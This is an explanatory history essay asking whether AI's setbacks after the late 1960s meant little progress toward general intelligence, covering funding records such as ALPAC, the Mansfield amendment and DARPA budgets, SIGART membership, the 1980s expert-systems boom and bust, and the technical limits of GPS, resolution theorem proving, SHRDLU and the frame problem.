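# Did AI's setbacks after the late 1960s mean little progress toward general intelligence? The evidence from the 1970s to 2007

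## The late-1960s setback and the three claims it is used to support

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the summer of 1956, when a small group of scientists met at Dartmouth College to work on machines that could think. Within about ten years, they and their students had programs that proved theorems, played checkers and solved puzzles. In the late 1960s, the first general problem-solving programs stopped improving, and some of the agencies funding the work began to lose patience. Funding and interest fell in the years that followed, a period people later called an "AI winter".

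Many writers conclude that because AI research stalled in that winter, computers came little or no closer to general intelligence over the next four decades. They may be right, but budget figures can't establish this, because it is a claim about what programs could do.

### What the founders wanted

AI researchers aimed at general intelligence from the beginning. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group of ten could make a significant advance on at least one of these in two months. They also thought computers' limited speed and memory were less of an obstacle than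 people's inability to write good enough programs.

John McCarthy went on to found an AI laboratory at Stanford, Marvin Minsky one at MIT, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon one together at Carnegie Mellon. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that all four were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Their laboratories dominated the field for decades.

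They also readily put dates on their predictions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collected some of these forecasts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth proposers, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen years. Neither prediction came true in time. Haigh points out that people made equally rash predictions in those years about computer graphics and databases, and that those fields eventually met and exceeded them. AI didn't, and some of its reputation for failure comes from that comparison. But a field can miss its founders' deadlines by a wide margin and still make substantial progress.

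### Symbolic AI, narrow AI, general intelligence and AGI

All four prizewinners favoured symbolic AI, in which programs represent facts as explicit symbols and manipulate them by coded rules. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956, for example, stored logical formulas as strings of symbols and applied rules of inference to them (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"). It searched for a chain of steps connecting the axioms to the theorem. The main rival approach trained networks of simulated neurons by adjusting numerical weights until the network gave the right answers, so nobody had to write the rules.

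A narrow AI program is built for one kind of task, and its skill does not carry over to others. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s improved with experience, but it could learn only checkers. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, put most of the AI of the early 2000s in this class, including programs for chess, medical diagnosis and driving. They said some of these programs did their jobs extremely well.

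General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones the designer did not prepare for. A new employee, for example, can learn an unfamiliar filing system, write to customers she has never met and work out the bus route home without being trained for any of these tasks. But people are less general than this example suggests. Pennachin and Goertzel cite research in which most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Generality is a matter of degree, and it depends more on learning than on how many things a system can already do. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, repeats a definition he and Goertzel gave earlier, that a general system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". By that definition, a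 program that knows one game and can learn another is more general than a program with fifty built-in skills that cannot learn any more.

Researchers adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2000s for work aimed directly at general intelligence. One example is Pennachin and Goertzel's project Novamente, a single system meant to combine ideas from several branches of AI and work in any domain. "Human-level AI" overlaps with AGI, but it refers specifically to a machine that can do most of what people can do.

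### When was the winter?

AI ran into several kinds of trouble in the late 1960s, though nobody at the time called it a winter. A 1966 report by ALPAC, a government committee, ended most American funding for machine translation. Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of the simplest neural networks. Congress began to tie military research money to military needs, and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had solved little beyond simple puzzles.

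The phrase "AI Winter" dates from 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held in the middle of an AI boom. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case for the next five years, which he thought unlikely. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and every startup would fail, funding would disappear, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

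The phrase "AI winter" began as a forecast, mostly about money and reputation. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh judges that events had closely matched McDermott's forecast by the end of the 1980s. Writers later applied the phrase to the 1970s as well, and they have never agreed on which years it covers. The usual dates, 1974 to 1980 for the first winter and 1987 to 1993 for the second, appear in a 2014 version of the online encyclopedia article *AI winter*. (The same version puts Minsky on the 1984 panel, but he isn't among the five panellists Drew McDermott introduces in the transcript.) Slides from Stanford's AI course CS221 apply the label "first AI winter" to the ALPAC report of 1966. Mitchell describes an optimistic spring that lasted into the early 1970s, followed by a winter. Haigh denies that the 1970s had a winter and suspects that online summaries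 have spread the idea more than historical scholarship has. He accepts the later slump but says it lasted about two decades, much longer than most writers say.

The disagreement affects any claim that little happened "after the winter". Counting from 1966 includes nearly all the work on expert systems, while counting from 1987 leaves out their rise and begins with their collapse. Expert systems are programs that reason with rules collected from human specialists in one field. "The late 1960s" is the safer starting point, because it refers to the first signs of trouble and doesn't depend on how anyone dates a winter.

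### Three claims in one word

"Winter" packs together three claims:

- money and interest fell;
- research produced less;
- machines came no nearer to general intelligence.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose a laboratory wants to build a machine that can translate between any two languages. If its budget halves, but the staff work as fast as before and the machine goes from two languages to ten, only the claim about money is true. If the budget holds and the staff produce half as many results, but one of them is a method for learning a new language from raw text, only the claim about research output is true, because the laboratory is closer to its goal. If money and results both grow every year, but every result is a better French–English dictionary, only the claim of little progress is true, because the laboratory is no closer to its goal.

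The real history has similar episodes. In 1984 money was plentiful. Roger Schank of Yale told the panel that an official from the Pentagon's research agency had complained to him of having more money than scientists to spend it on. Yet Schank saw fewer and fewer people working on the hard problems, because building products was easier and paid better. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, whose own expert system was in commercial use at the computer maker DEC, thought everyone in the room would agree that "we haven't yet made much progress". These remarks should be discounted somewhat, because Schank was trying to recruit young scientists and McDermott was arguing for continued support of a science whose best discoveries, he said, were still to come. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, on the same panel, thought the field had justified its support and that the previous five years had turned up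 important new problems. But nobody there treated the size of the budgets as a measure of scientific progress.

After the bust, interest in AI as a whole fell and grants became harder to win. But Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. Researchers turned to reasoning with probabilities, to robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and again to neural networks.

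That leaves open whether any of the new work led towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Mitchell quotes, attacked the habit of counting every improved program as a step along a single path to true AI. He called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The warning is fair, but it doesn't settle any particular case. The first small rockets didn't reach the moon either, but what people learned from one attempt was useful in the next. In AI, the evidence to look for is transfer, the reuse of a program, a method or a learned skill on a task it was not made for.

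### Failed effort and absent effort

Suppose that by some date no machine has general intelligence. If many capable people worked on the problem for years with proper resources, their failure is evidence that the goal is hard or that their approach was wrong. The lack of results is much weaker evidence if hardly anyone tried.

The size of the difference can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a large, serious programme has an 80 per cent chance of a clear breakthrough within ten years if general intelligence is within reach, and a 10 per cent chance if it is far off. The probability of ten years without a breakthrough is then 20 per cent if the goal is near and 90 per cent if it is far. That outcome is 4.5 times as likely on the pessimistic view, which is a good reason to move towards that view. If a few people work on the problem in their spare time instead, with chances of 8 and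 1 per cent, the probabilities of no breakthrough are 92 and 99 per cent. The ratio is then only about 1.08, so a decade without a breakthrough should change people's views only slightly.

Several researchers thought that AI after the 1970s was closer to the spare-time case. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that few AI researchers still worked directly on general intelligence, and that the subject had acquired the reputation of a perpetual motion machine. Wang dates the mainstream's turn to special-purpose solutions to the 1970s and 1980s. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a 1991 paper that Haigh quotes, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". All of them were promoting their own programmes, which were easier to justify if the goal had been neglected than if it was hopeless. Pennachin and Goertzel also list several large projects that aimed at general intelligence and fell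 short, and say that most people left the problem because it was difficult. If they are right about that, the neglect is partly a result of earlier failures, and the two kinds of evidence are harder to separate than the invented numbers suggest.

A serious failure may count against the goal of general intelligence or only against the method used to pursue it. Newell and Simon held that a system for manipulating symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If such a system is necessary, no other method can work, and trouble with symbolic programs counts against the whole enterprise. Otherwise, it may show only that the field's founders chose the wrong method.

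The verdict also depends on which research counts as an attempt at general intelligence. Much narrow work rested on the assumption that solving small problems separately would add up to solving the large one. Anyone who accepts this assumption has to count decades of specialised research as effort towards general intelligence, which makes the lack of a result more damning. Rejecting it, as Dreyfus did, allows one to deny that the specialised successes were progress towards that goal, but it also removes most of those years from the record of serious attempts. Critics of AI have sometimes been inconsistent, counting the years spent on chess programs as failed attempts at general intelligence while denying that the programs were any progress towards it.

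### Why stop at 2007

By 2007 the people who still wanted to build general intelligence called it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too provocative, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They later learned that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future weapons. The book was out by 2006, when about forty researchers attended a first AGI workshop.

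In 2007, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was not yet the dominant approach. Haigh describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s and singles out 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat every rival in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers in 2007 could therefore openly assess forty years of work on general intelligence, but they did not know which of the existing methods would soon become dominant.

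## Whether AI research shrank: money, members and conferences, 1966 to 2007

Some records of AI budgets, membership and conference attendance show a decline after the late 1960s. The clearest case is machine translation, which American agencies had funded for about a decade, mostly in the hope of reading Russian documents more cheaply.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In April 1964 a joint group from the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge whether machine translation research deserved more money. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the members thought such research could be worth funding either as an intellectually challenging field or as a way to save money or meet a practical need, but they judged machine translation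 only on savings and need. They found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The machines' output was mostly decipherable, but it was slow to read and sometimes wrong, and correcting it could take as long as translating from scratch. In November 1966 the committee reported "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

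The report's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* put government spending at some $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American translation research got nearer $12–13 million. The larger figure includes about $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as translation research. It also includes smaller sums for conferences, a British group and the committee itself, and military grants that were probably spent mostly on computer equipment. Even the lower figure was large for the time. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, MIT's Project MAC gave AI about a third of its $2.3 million a year, or less than $0.8 million.

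Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years, though the committee was not the only cause. Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had ended their projects before it reported, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The committee still recommended basic research on computer methods for handling language, and Pierce separately urged the National Science Foundation to fund this on a fairly large scale.

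The poor translations were evidence of what the programs could do, but the committee also gave heavy weight to the surplus of human translators, which had no bearing on the programs' abilities.

### Congress, ARPA and the Mansfield amendment

Most other American AI depended on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the Pentagon. Since 1962 it had given a few laboratories large sums without asking for specific results. In November 1969 Congress put that arrangement at risk by passing a defence act whose section 203 barred the military from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Historians call this clause the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, though The Harvard Crimson (1969) credited it to Senator Fulbright of Arkansas.

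Congress passed the law tying ARPA to military needs in 1969. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives the year as 1973, but auditors were already reporting on the law's effects in June 1970, and Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that Congress repealed it the year after passing it. The date matters because 1973 was also the year of the Lighthill report, an attack on AI commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, and a law passed that year could look like part of the same loss of faith in AI. The law came out of the Vietnam War and worries about military influence over universities, and it applied to every science the Pentagon paid for.

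Its immediate effect was small. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to check what the Pentagon had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the army, navy and air force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, which accounted for about 2 per cent of that year's research budget. The navy gave up a study of tooth decay, and the air force a study of violent social protest. ARPA disqualified nothing. Its director told a House committee that the agency had already reviewed all its projects for military value in late 1967 and early 1968. The auditors thought ARPA had interpreted the law generously. One project they questioned was a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioural scientists.

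The Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply with the law even after the law no longer applied. In 1972 Congress also renamed the agency DARPA, adding a D for "Defense". Larry Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, recalled "considerable paperwork" and a need to show more development work alongside the research. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford barely fell in this period, but that the agency increasingly wanted interim reports and tangible results.

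George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, was much stricter. He thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", as Roland and Shiman quote him, and he made them promise concrete products by fixed dates. He also drastically cut speech research. Roland and Shiman say the research had missed its targets, but J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office, remembered it as having met its main objectives.

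Roland and Shiman give the best figures on DARPA's support for computing research in the 1970s. At the start of the decade, DARPA's computing office spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied work. In the second half, those proportions were roughly reversed, and Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat. If the total stays the same, that shift cuts basic research by about a third, and inflation cuts it further. DARPA's whole budget, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979. These figures don't isolate AI, because the office also paid for computer networks and other projects, but they are strong evidence that DARPA's support for open-ended computing research shrank.

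### Haigh's case against a first winter

DARPA was AI's richest sponsor, but most people interested in AI never had a DARPA contract. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh therefore looked for measures of the wider community. His main measure is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART began in 1966 and published a bulletin of news and research abstracts.

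SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what are supposed to have been AI's worst years, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 19 per cent a year from 1969 to 1973 and about 23 per cent a year from 1973 to 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

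Two other measures also suggest that AI research did not shrink in the 1970s. The field's main international conference drew nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. In Google's Ngram data, which track how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed English, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Growth in the phrase's use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most writers consider a golden age for AI.

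These figures rule out a general collapse of interest in the 1970s, but they are a less certain measure of how much research was done. People could join SIGART without a laboratory, grant or publication, and its bulletin later described part of the AI community as a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields". Word counts are an even weaker measure of research, because they include books attacking AI as well as books promoting it.

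Computing was also booming. According to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. That is growth of about 20 per cent a year, close to SIGART's average of about 21 per cent between 1969 and 1978. SIGART grew much faster than the ACM, but only about as fast as the number of new computer science graduates. Haigh calls his figures a first step and suspects that student numbers, publications and conference attendance would show the same steady growth.

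### The laboratories that felt the cuts

Haigh argues that so many people remember a winter because the researchers who later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs came from the few places that had received DARPA's large, informal grants. The National Research Council likewise describes two tiers of DARPA-funded laboratories, with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at the top and universities such as Maryland, Rutgers and Texas below them.

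Not all leading AI researchers remembered the period as bleak. Nils Nilsson worked at SRI, whose robot project lost its funding. Yet his book *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) puts the years from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s under the heading "Efflorescence" and covers the robot's funding troubles in one section of that part.

If these laboratories were also the ones most committed to general intelligence, the field could have grown while doing less work on its original goal. They probably were. Their leaders included the founders who had set that goal, and for ten to fifteen years DARPA's terms let them treat their research as almost free of immediate applications. SRI's robot, Shakey, needed planning, language and vision to work together in one machine, which made it a more general project than most. After the Lighthill report and a similar American review, DARPA moved money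 out of robotics and into work with a military purpose. (Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that the British report had any effect in the United States.)

Peter Hart's career shows how the number of people working on machines with broad abilities could fall without anyone leaving AI. At SRI, Hart helped to invent A*, a general method for finding the shortest route through a set of possibilities. When funding for robot research ran out, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, he turned to an expert system for geology. He then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 he co-founded an expert-systems company. He was an AI researcher throughout, but would probably have stopped counting as someone working on machines with broad abilities in the 1970s.

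Nobody seems to have made such a count, so the size of the shift is unknown. As a rough guide, SIGART's membership rose to 2.8 times its 1973 level in five years, so the share of members working on general intelligence would have had to drop by almost two-thirds for their number to fall. That is possible, because many of the newcomers came to AI from other fields or wanted to apply it. But the National Research Council also found that most of the founders kept working on basic questions about intelligence, and that mainly some of their students and other younger researchers turned to applications. General work probably became a smaller share of the field, but it is much less clear whether the amount of it fell.

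Even a perfect head count would measure activity, not progress. The MIT AI project started in 1957 with two assistant professors, a few mathematics graduate students, two programmers, a secretary, a room and a keypunch machine. Within a few years, that group and its counterparts at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and the RAND Corporation had produced much of the work the field was built on. We can't tell from membership figures whether the 3,500 members of 1978 achieved more or less than these early researchers.

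### The boom of the 1980s

In the early 1980s money returned, this time from companies as well as governments. Investors backed startups that sold expert systems or the tools for building them. Hart remembered about one new venture forming each week. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

Governments were partly responding to Japan. In October 1981, as Roland and Shiman recount, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers, which were supposed to be capable of human intelligence. The United States was ahead of Japan in almost every part of computing, but Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, campaigned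 for a national programme in reply, which he compared to the space shuttle. Britain started a programme called Alvey, and Europe started one called ESPRIT.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the increase in public funding to fear of Japan. Roland and Shiman describe that fear as one of several causes. Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement, on the condition that its budget would grow. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. By 1982 the office's budget had already recovered to $82 million.

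DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. The money was for faster computers and for speech, vision, language and expert systems. DARPA chose three test applications: an assistant for air force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the army and a battle-management system for the navy. About 60 per cent of the funds went to industry.

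The National Research Council printed federal spending on AI research for the first years of the programme. These are its figures, in millions of dollars, with Strategic Computing included:

| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94.0 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252.0 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257.0 | 67% |
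| 1988 | 86.0 | 188.0 | 274.0 | 69% |

Funding for applied work grew faster, but funding for basic research also nearly doubled in four years, so it is hard to blame a lack of money for any neglect of general intelligence in the mid-1980s. Skilled people may have been scarcer than funds, as Roger Schank complained on the 1984 panel. The growth in basic research also doesn't show how much money went to general intelligence, since the category would include both a grant for a theory of vision and a grant for a general reasoning system.

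### The bust and the long slump

Federal spending on AI was still higher in 1988 than in 1987, the year from which many writers date the second winter. The trouble started in the market and in DARPA's showcase projects. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Companies that had bought expert systems to save money on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the systems. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few firms could afford that many.

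DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, although work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later ones. Speech recognition went well, but several other parts of DARPA's Strategic Computing program disappointed. The agency's leaders then turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

Attendance at the main American AI conference, run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), peaked in the mid-1980s, then fell sharply and was stable from 1995 at a far lower level (Menzies 2003, *21st-Century AI*). The figures start in 1984, when the boom was already under way, so they can't show whether the later meetings were smaller than those before the boom or had merely lost the people who came because of it.

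Haigh's combined count for AI conferences, published in Communications of the ACM, peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, printed mentions of "artificial intelligence" had also fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency. By these measures, AI was still in its slump in 2007.

Funding after 1988 is harder to trace. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, according to the National Research Council. But in 1995 another DARPA programme spent roughly $60 million on applying intelligent systems and software to military needs. Both budgets covered more than AI, so neither can extend the table above, but they suggest that the shift towards applied work continued after the boom ended.

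Scarcer grants meant fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. But Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover, though for only nine lecture hours. The decline may also have been mainly American and British, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

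Commercial use grew too. The number of American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the patent rules probably account for some of the increase. Menzies, introducing a magazine issue meant to celebrate the field, thought AI had become routine technology and had settled at a sustainable level. His account and Haigh's can both be true of the same years, because Menzies was looking at working tools and Haigh at public attention and money. Private firms obtained most of the patents, and many of these firms built AI into larger products. The National Research Council noted that none of the commercial systems it described had shown general human intelligence.

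The counts also miss people who did related work under other names. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that IBM did not class its statistical speech recognition as AI, and that researchers on neural networks usually called their subject machine learning. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987, had grown much larger than the AAAI meeting by the 2010s. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

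## Why the general problem solvers of the 1960s did not scale up

The best technical case for "little progress" begins with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and J.C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, began developing in 1957. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, mixed its search methods with facts about logic. In GPS they separated the two, so that one search method could work on any problem that a person described in the right form.

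### How GPS worked

GPS starts with a description of the present state, a description of the goal and a list of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces this kind of difference.
3. Apply the operator. If its conditions don't hold yet, make them a subgoal and go back to step 1.

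Suppose GPS has to turn the formula "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". The first difference is that S is on the wrong side of "and". GPS looks up "change position" in its table, finds a rule for swapping the two sides, and gets "(not-P implies Q) and S". The next difference is that this formula has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS looks up "change connective", finds the rule that "not-A implies B" means the same as "A or B", and gets "(P or Q) and S". Swapping P and Q completes the proof.

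Unlike that proof, in which every rule applies immediately, a puzzle about a monkey requires subgoals. The monkey is at the door, a box is by the window, and bananas hang from the ceiling in the middle of the room. The most important difference between the current state and the goal is that the monkey has no bananas, so GPS selects "grasp". The monkey can grasp them only while standing on the box under the bananas, so getting there becomes a subgoal. The box is in the wrong place, so GPS selects "push", which requires the monkey to be beside the box. The finished plan is to walk to the window, push the box under the bananas, climb it and grasp them.

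Pennachin and Goertzel think any mind would probably need something like this algorithm for planning, but they object that GPS applied it too rigidly and learned nothing from the problems it solved.

### Eleven tasks

George Ernst tested how general the method was in a 1966 thesis at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which he and Newell revised as the book *GPS* (1969). He extended the program and gave it eleven kinds of task. For each of them, a person first had to decide what would count as a state and which operators the program could use:

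| Task | What a state described | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | who is on each river bank, and where the boat is | ferry people across |
| Father and sons | the same, with a limit on the boat's load | ferry people across |
| Tower of Hanoi | which discs are on which peg | move one disc |
| Monkey and bananas | where the monkey, box and bananas are | walk, push, climb, grasp |
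| Three coins | which coins show heads, and the moves made so far | turn over two coins |
| Water jugs | how much water each jug holds | fill, empty, pour |
| Bridges of Königsberg | the walker's position and the bridges crossed | cross a bridge |
| Integration | a formula containing an integral | apply a rule of calculus or algebra |
| Logic | a set of logical statements | apply a rule of inference |
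| Parsing | a string of words or phrases | apply a rule of grammar |
| Letter series | a partial description of the pattern | add a relation such as "next letter" |

The person also had to define the possible differences and rank them by importance. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. If a misplaced large disc ranks above a misplaced small one, GPS tries to move the largest disc first and makes clearing the smaller ones out of the way a subgoal. With this ranking, it needs hardly any search. With the ranking reversed, it would put the smallest disc in place first and soon have to move it again.

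GPS was also limited in the arguments it could express. Nobody can walk through old Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved this in 1736 by counting the bridges that touch each piece of land. GPS could only try one walk after another, because none of its operators could express an argument about all walks together.

The study is good evidence that one method can cover logic, calculus, grammar and river-crossing puzzles. But the examples were small, and specialised programs did much better. James Slagle's SAINT, written in 1961 for integration alone, solved 84 of 86 problems, most of them from MIT examinations. Much of the generality also came from the people who prepared the tasks. Once somebody has turned a letter puzzle into a search through possible patterns, much less of the problem is left for the program to solve. Choosing how to describe a task was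 hard enough that Ernst and Newell wrote a separate paper about it, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967).

The puzzles were easy partly by design. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the first AI programs each tackled one difficult task, such as playing chess or proving theorems. From the mid-1960s, many researchers wanted programs with common sense, and the monkey puzzle became useful because it was trivial for people. The easiness of the puzzles is therefore weak evidence against GPS. Its more serious problem was searching for solutions to longer puzzles.

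### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and offers ten choices at each step. There are then 10^20 possible sequences. A program that knew one position halfway along the right route could do two separate searches of ten steps, each with 10^10 sequences. Four evenly spaced positions would leave five searches of only four steps:

| Positions known in advance | Sequences to try | Time at 1,000 a second |
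|---|---|---|
| none | 10^20 | about 3 billion years |
| the halfway point | 2 × 10^10 | about 8 months |
| four evenly spaced points | 5 × 10^4 | 50 seconds |

Splitting the search saves so much because the trials in the two halves are added together rather than multiplied. But the program has to know the halfway point. There may be 10^10 positions ten steps from the start, and any of them could be the right one. Trying each in turn, with a ten-step search on either side, would take 10^10 × 2 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^20 trials, twice as many as the original search. To finish within a year, the program would have to guess the right position on its first try.

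A program can partly avoid this problem by searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, which takes roughly 2 × 10^10 trials even without being given the halfway point. But it then has to store about 10^10 positions, far more than any computer of 1970 could hold. It also needs a completely specified goal and actions that it can trace backwards. "Win the game" is not specific enough, because millions of different positions would satisfy it.

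Faster computers help little. In this example, a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. GPS used differences and subgoals to guess useful positions along the route. This worked very well when a person had ranked the differences correctly, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody could be sure of the right ranking for an unfamiliar problem.

### Resolution theorem proving

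Logic seemed to offer a way to do without hand-made differences. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference designed for computers. It lets a program conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". For example, if the box is by the window or by the door, and it isn't by the window, it must be by the door. To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's denial to the known facts and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

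Resolution needs no other rule of inference. If a statement in the standard logic of "all" and "some" follows from the facts, a program using resolution will find a proof as long as it eventually tries every combination. In 1969 Cordell Green used resolution in a single program that answered questions, made plans and wrote small computer programs. It was more general than GPS because a person had to supply only the facts and the question.

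The general problem solvers of the 1960s did not scale up because the number of combinations grew too quickly. Suppose a program starts with 100 statements, and one pair in ten yields a new one. The first round compares 4,950 pairs and adds 495 statements. The second adds about 17,000, and the third has to compare about 158 million pairs. Most of the new statements are true but don't help with the proof. The program may also run forever if the statement it is trying to prove doesn't follow from the facts. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always detect this.

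Researchers found ways to avoid many of the useless combinations. The programming language Prolog, which dates from 1972, restricts the form of the statements and the order in which the computer tries them. It is fast enough for practical work, but the programmer has to arrange the facts so that the search goes well, and so puts some of the knowledge about how to solve the problem back into the program by hand.

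### SHRDLU's blocks world

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT and published in 1972, was the most impressive demonstration of the period. The program conversed in typed English about coloured blocks and pyramids on an imaginary table. It stacked them on request, queried impossible or ambiguous orders, and answered questions about what it had done earlier.

SHRDLU combined grammar with knowledge of the scene. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean to put the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. Grammar alone can't show which is meant, but the program could check whether the scene contained a pyramid on a block. Few earlier language programs had combined grammar, meaning and reasoning so closely.

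The method depended on having a complete description of a tiny world. If SHRDLU found no record of a pyramid on a block, there was no such pyramid. In an ordinary room, a missing record usually means only that nobody has written the fact down. Size was also a problem. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, such as "this one on that one", while 10,000 objects form about 100 million. Everyday conversation also refers to promises, debts and illnesses, which nobody had described as tidily as blocks.

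### The frame problem

Programs had trouble reasoning about change even in a small world. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what became known as the frame problem, which is how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged. They wrote facts about actions in logic so that a program could prove that a plan would work. But if the program has only the fact that painting a box makes it red, it cannot prove that a box by the window is still there after being painted. It also needs the fact that painting a box does not move it.

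Suppose a world has 50 actions and 200 facts, and each action changes four facts. The programmer needs 200 statements about what changes and 9,800 about what doesn't. In a plan of 20 steps, the program may have to prove 3,920 times that a fact stayed the same. The number of statements grows with actions times facts, and the number of proofs with steps times facts. Both grow far more slowly than the number of possible plans, but the extra proofs slow every step of a search that is already infeasible.

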